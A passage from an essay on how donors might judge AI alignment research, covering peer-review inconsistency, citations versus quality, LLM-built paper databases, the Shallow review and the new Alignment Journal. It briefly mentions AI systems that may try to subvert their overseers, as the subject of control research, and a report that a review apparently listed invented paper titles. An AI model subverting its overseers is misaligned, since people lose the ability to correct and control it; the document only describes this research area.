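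More recent evidence comes from ICLR, which makes its reviews public. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate what a second committee would have decided. The two committees disagreed on about 20 to 25 percent of papers, and this rate showed no robust trend even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The true rate may be somewhat higher. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it estimated 21.9 percent disagreement, compared with 26.6 percent between the real committees.

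A paper's topic also affects its chance of acceptance. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic. Among papers with an average score of about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6 percent in the five most successful topics and 6.6 percent in the five least successful. The typical gap between two topics at that score was much smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026. That year, ICLR accepted 32.5 percent of papers on ten fast-growing topics, such as using language models as judges, and 24.6 percent of papers on ten older topics, such as transfer learning.

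Xu and colleagues did not show that these differences are unfair, since decision-makers may know things the scores leave out. Even so, a donor who compares two alignment groups by their acceptances is partly comparing the topics they work on. A group that studies language models may get papers accepted more easily than an equally good group whose subject has gone out of fashion.

### Do good reviews or many citations go with quality?

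Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the submissions' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

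That conclusion is a little too strong. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when one of the variables has a narrow range. The comparison is also between two proxies, so if review scores and citations disagree, either could be wrong, or they could be measuring different things. The best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clear writing explains this, because it makes reviewers more confident and a paper easier to cite. If they are right, an alignment paper whose main point is hidden, as Larks thought it was in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, would lose citations for reasons unrelated to its result.

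Expert ratings are a better standard of comparison. Thelwall and colleagues compared citations with expert ratings from the UK's 2021 research evaluation and found the strongest agreement in medicine and the natural sciences. The correlation was 0.57 in chemistry, 0.35 in mathematics, and lowest in the arts and humanities. Waiting longer for citations to build up made little difference.

These ratings are imperfect too. Two assessors rated each piece of work, and each assessor had about 370 pieces to rate in roughly a year, so some ratings were probably hasty, which would weaken the correlations. But assessors in 11 of the 34 subject panels could consult citation data when they disagreed, which would strengthen the correlations. The study also left out conference papers, covering only journal articles that researchers had chosen as their best work.

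Van Raan's claim that citations work better for groups than for individuals has some support. Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier studies in which departments' average citations correlated with their average ratings at 0.7 to 0.9 in several subjects. Alignment organisations are usually too small to benefit much from this. Riedel and Deibel's database has 360 core items, which is about 21 per organisation over five years, or four a year. Cortes and Lawrence similarly warned about judging researchers by how many papers they place at top conferences, especially early in a career or over a short period, when a few lucky or unlucky decisions make a large difference.

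None of these studies measured relevance to alignment. The NeurIPS and ICLR committees were choosing papers for machine learning conferences, and the UK assessors rated originality, significance and rigour. Riedel and Deibel sorted papers by relevance, but they only decided whether each one belonged in the database, and did so without technical expertise. A direct test would have several alignment researchers rate the same papers for relevance, without seeing the venues or citation counts, and then compare their ratings with both. It would also show how much the researchers agreed.

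## After the reviews ended, 2022 to 2026

At the end of August, Larks (2022) announced plans in *Larks's Quick takes* to stop writing the reviews after six years, letting readers know in case someone else wanted to take over. The reviews took a lot of time, and Larks was busy and had many conflicts of interest. Larks had written them partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

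Another reason was that Larks no longer saw how the reviews could help small donors. Large funders, such as Open Philanthropy and the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, now paid for much more of the field. If a small donor gave to a large organisation that these funders supported, the funders would probably reduce their own funding by the same amount. If the funders had turned down a large organisation, a small donor who disagreed with them was quite likely wrong. If the funders had never heard of a small organisation, Larks probably couldn't help the donor either.

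This argument depends on large funders judging research well, and Larks gave no evidence that they did. It also depends on those funders continuing to exist, and FTX went bankrupt less than three months later.

Nuño Sempere replied that Larks could hire a research assistant, because few people investigated the whole field in depth. Sempere thought the reviews could now do the most good by changing the minds of large funders. Ozzie Gooen suggested that their total benefit might be higher than ever, since the field was busier and funders had more decisions to make. But Gooen added that Larks was probably giving up more to write them, because Larks's time had become more valuable.

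In a later comment, Larks called the reviews a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and said it was never clear how many people they helped. The reviews got a lot of upvotes on the forum, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors told Larks, sometimes years later, that the reviews had helped them, but they generally didn't say how much. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. Larks had the same trouble judging the reviews that donors have judging papers, because upvotes, like citations, are easy to count but are weak evidence that anyone made a better decision.

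### More papers than one person can read

A single reader could hardly repeat those reviews now. In 2026 a small project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 9 papers from 2019 as AI safety, 101 from 2023, and 999 from 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The 2025 share, 6.1 percent, is close to the 6.4 percent that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences, though both projects relied on language models and may share some mistakes.

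Reading those 999 papers at two hours each would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. It would still leave out everything researchers posted only on arXiv or the forums.

arXiv is struggling with volume too. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who went well beyond it. The new rule is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

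Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, and objects that the limit reflects how much time volunteers have, not how much science people are doing. The limit may also be easy to avoid. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

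The limit does not separate good papers from bad ones, since someone who writes two careless papers a month can still post both. The rapid growth in the number of papers also makes citation counts harder to compare across years. Far more new papers might now cite a 2024 paper than if output had stayed flat, so a donor who compares it with a paper from a slower period may overrate it.

### Maps without rankings

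The closest thing to a successor is a yearly survey that began in 2023. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, from the research firm Arb Research, is organised by research agenda, meaning a line of work that may span many papers and organisations.

The 2023 edition said that, unlike Larks's reviews, it was not mainly meant to direct donations. It included any agenda its writers had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. For most agendas it gave a short summary, an account of how the work might reduce risk, some of the people involved, and any critiques and funding information the writers could find. It listed criteria for judging an organisation, such as whether it could keep dangerous work secure, but did not score any organisations. It acknowledged that nobody, including its writers, had read all the material, and that it probably contained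 more than ten inaccurate claims. It referred prospective donors to funds and programmes with specialists in giving money away.

For the 2025 edition, the team searched arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. They added the papers of about 120 researchers and a year of posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. A language model filtered and sorted more than 3,000 links, and the team then reviewed the results by hand. They ended up with about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. They spent only about two hours on each entry. Like Larks, they used citations as a search tool, looking for critiques of a paper among the works that cited it.

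The team did make some judgements about relevance, guessing which problems on a list of known alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded, and whether it was meant for a world where alignment turns out to be easy or hard. But these judgements apply to whole agendas, so they are little help to a donor choosing between two groups working on the same agenda. The team also warned that leaving out a paper or a researcher was not strong evidence against them.

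A reader from AE Studio, one of the organisations covered, found that the three works listed under its agenda had correct links but invented titles. The critique listed beside them did not exist, and its link was an obvious placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had made them up. The team told another reader that they had written the review entirely themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. Whatever the cause, nobody had compared the titles with the linked works, which would have taken a few minutes.

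### Papers that language models read

Some people have also delegated the reading to language models. In 2026 a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety built a database of safety papers, mainly to make relevant work and datasets easier to find. The trader first asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find as many safety papers and existing lists of them as it could, which produced about 350 papers. The trader then collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000. Claude confidently classified roughly 3,000 of them as AI safety papers, read them, and recorded a summary, tags, authors and year for each.

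This is a sensible use of citations because it does not reward popularity. A paper enters the pool because of the works it cites, even if nobody has cited it yet. But blog posts and other work outside arXiv are under-represented, and the result depends on the 350 starting papers. A mathematician who wrote about alignment but mostly cited other mathematicians could easily miss the threshold of three.

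Claude also scored the papers for novelty and applicability, but the trader advised readers not to rely much on the scores. By then the database held almost 4,000 papers, and the trader had the impression that most were not substantive, because academics build careers on novel papers that other academics cite. Larks had made a similar complaint in 2018. The trader's impression is weaker evidence than Larks's complaint, since the trader had spent about a month in the field and Claude had done most of the reading.

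The researchers who ran the conference count tried to trace who had produced and funded the safety papers. They searched the full text of about 2,300 of them for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed connection.

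When each paper counted only for the organisation that led it, the training programme MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When papers counted for every affiliated organisation, big companies dominated, and Google DeepMind had 107. As with Larks's reviews and the 2020 database, the ranking depends heavily on how one divides credit.

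Neither project provides much evidence of a paper's quality. The language model in the conference project scored how central safety was to each paper on a seven-point scale, which is closer to measuring relevance than a citation count is. But it used only the title and abstract. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which never mentions the mesa-optimisers that made it interesting to Larks, might well have scored badly.

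The conference data are more useful as evidence about venues. In eight years of accepted papers, the model found only nine on control, which studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 22 outputs on control from one year. The two projects may define control differently, and the 22 can include forum posts. Even so, a donor who looked only at the top conferences would probably have missed much of this work.

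In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers that the project could check had one. The search missed some connections, and outside researchers may care about safety too. But if most safety papers at these conferences now come from people whom safety donors don't fund, donors have more reason to ask whether someone else would soon have written a particular paper anyway.

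### Experts and league tables

Larks expected large funders to make most of the decisions, and at least one public funder has recruited experts to help. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million and computing power worth up to £5 million. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter among the project's advisers. Kolter co-wrote one of the two early papers on verification whose importance Riedel could not see from the abstracts. An adviser like that should be much better at recognising notable work, provided the advisers read what applicants have written and don't just lend their names.

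Public comparisons still often use citations. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory publishes tables of the countries and organisations that produce the most AI safety articles, with the average number of citations beside each. Carnegie Mellon University comes first among organisations, with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024 and an average of 90.3 citations. Tsinghua University is second, with 588 articles and an average of 56.5. The top ten are all universities, research institutes or technology companies. The tables may interest a government that wants to know where safety research happens, but they don't list the small alignment charities that a donor might be choosing between.

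### A journal run by alignment researchers

Riedel is now one of the Alignment Journal's two managing editors. The other is Dan MacKinlay, formerly a research scientist at Australia's national information technology laboratory. The journal opened for submissions on October 22, 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026). Around that time, its home page listed a paper under review about whether AI agents that are not fully aligned can safely approve one another's actions.

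*The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier proposal, argued that researchers who publish only on arXiv or the Alignment Forum find it hard to get deep feedback. A commenter with several peer-reviewed physics papers doubted that a journal would help, and said the only useful thing a reviewer had ever pointed out to them was a typo.

The Alignment Journal's founders hope to get better reviews by paying for them. *An Alignment Journal*, their post on features and policies, suggests a starting rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed. A reviewer who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper within two weeks, and also wrote the public summary, would earn $1,500. Authors can suggest reviewers, but editors will typically invite at most one of those suggested. The founders also plan to announce submissions publicly so that any researcher can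 volunteer to review them, and they are trying out language models to find other candidates.

Eight senior editors have the final say on acceptance. An earlier post about the journal's organisation and scope, also called *The Alignment Journal*, gives three main criteria: correctness, insight and value. Correctness is the same as soundness. Insight means advancing a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and does not strictly require novelty. Value is close to relevance, and means that some alignment researchers would gain more from reading the paper now than from reading anything else. A donor could therefore treat acceptance as some evidence of relevance, which would be much harder to justify for acceptance at NeurIPS, but none of the criteria covers replaceability.

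The public summaries may be more useful to donors than the acceptances. For each accepted paper, one of its reviewers writes one to three paragraphs on its strengths, its weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. The founders tried this on the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference. It caused very little conflict between reviewers and authors, and reviewing cost about $850 a paper. Readers could have learned from a summary like this that *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* was about mesa-optimisers, even if the authors had left that out.

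However, authors who can't get a summary changed may withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes nothing. This gives reviewers and editors a reason to soften criticism. Rejected papers get no summary either, although their authors may choose to publish the discussion with the reviewers. So a donor will mostly see expert opinions of papers that the experts liked.

The journal's scope is narrow as well. A paper's main claim must still be important after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". *Logical Induction* would easily pass, but *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Larks thought excellent, probably would not, because editors will usually decline benchmark papers without sending them to reviewers. They will also usually decline interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Interpretability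 was the largest category in the conference count, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers.

Riedel wrote in a comment about scope that a new journal would be pointless if it left out the work that "actually matters". Many alignment researchers would say that experiments on today's models matter a great deal. The journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models, but a good experimental paper could still fall outside its scope, so readers will learn almost nothing about a paper's quality from its absence.

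Some good papers may also never reach the journal because authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference, although the editors will consider substantial expansions of conference papers. A young researcher who needs a job may reasonably prefer NeurIPS, which hiring committees have heard of. Authors must also post a preprint on arXiv or a similar server before submitting, so a forum post alone isn't enough. Larks made much the same demand of MIRI in 2017.

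The founders also acknowledge that editors might favour their friends when setting reviewers' pay, that outsiders might see the journal as just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and that a hostile reviewer could still sink a good paper anonymously. The advisory board can hear complaints against editors, which may help with individual disputes but not with assumptions that the whole field shares. The founders want many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who are more likely to notice such assumptions but may know less about what alignment researchers need.

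Nobody yet knows how consistent the reviewers will be. The founders could find out by repeating the NeurIPS experiment with some of their own submissions. They think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, so a second set of reviews for 50 papers would cost about $150,000.
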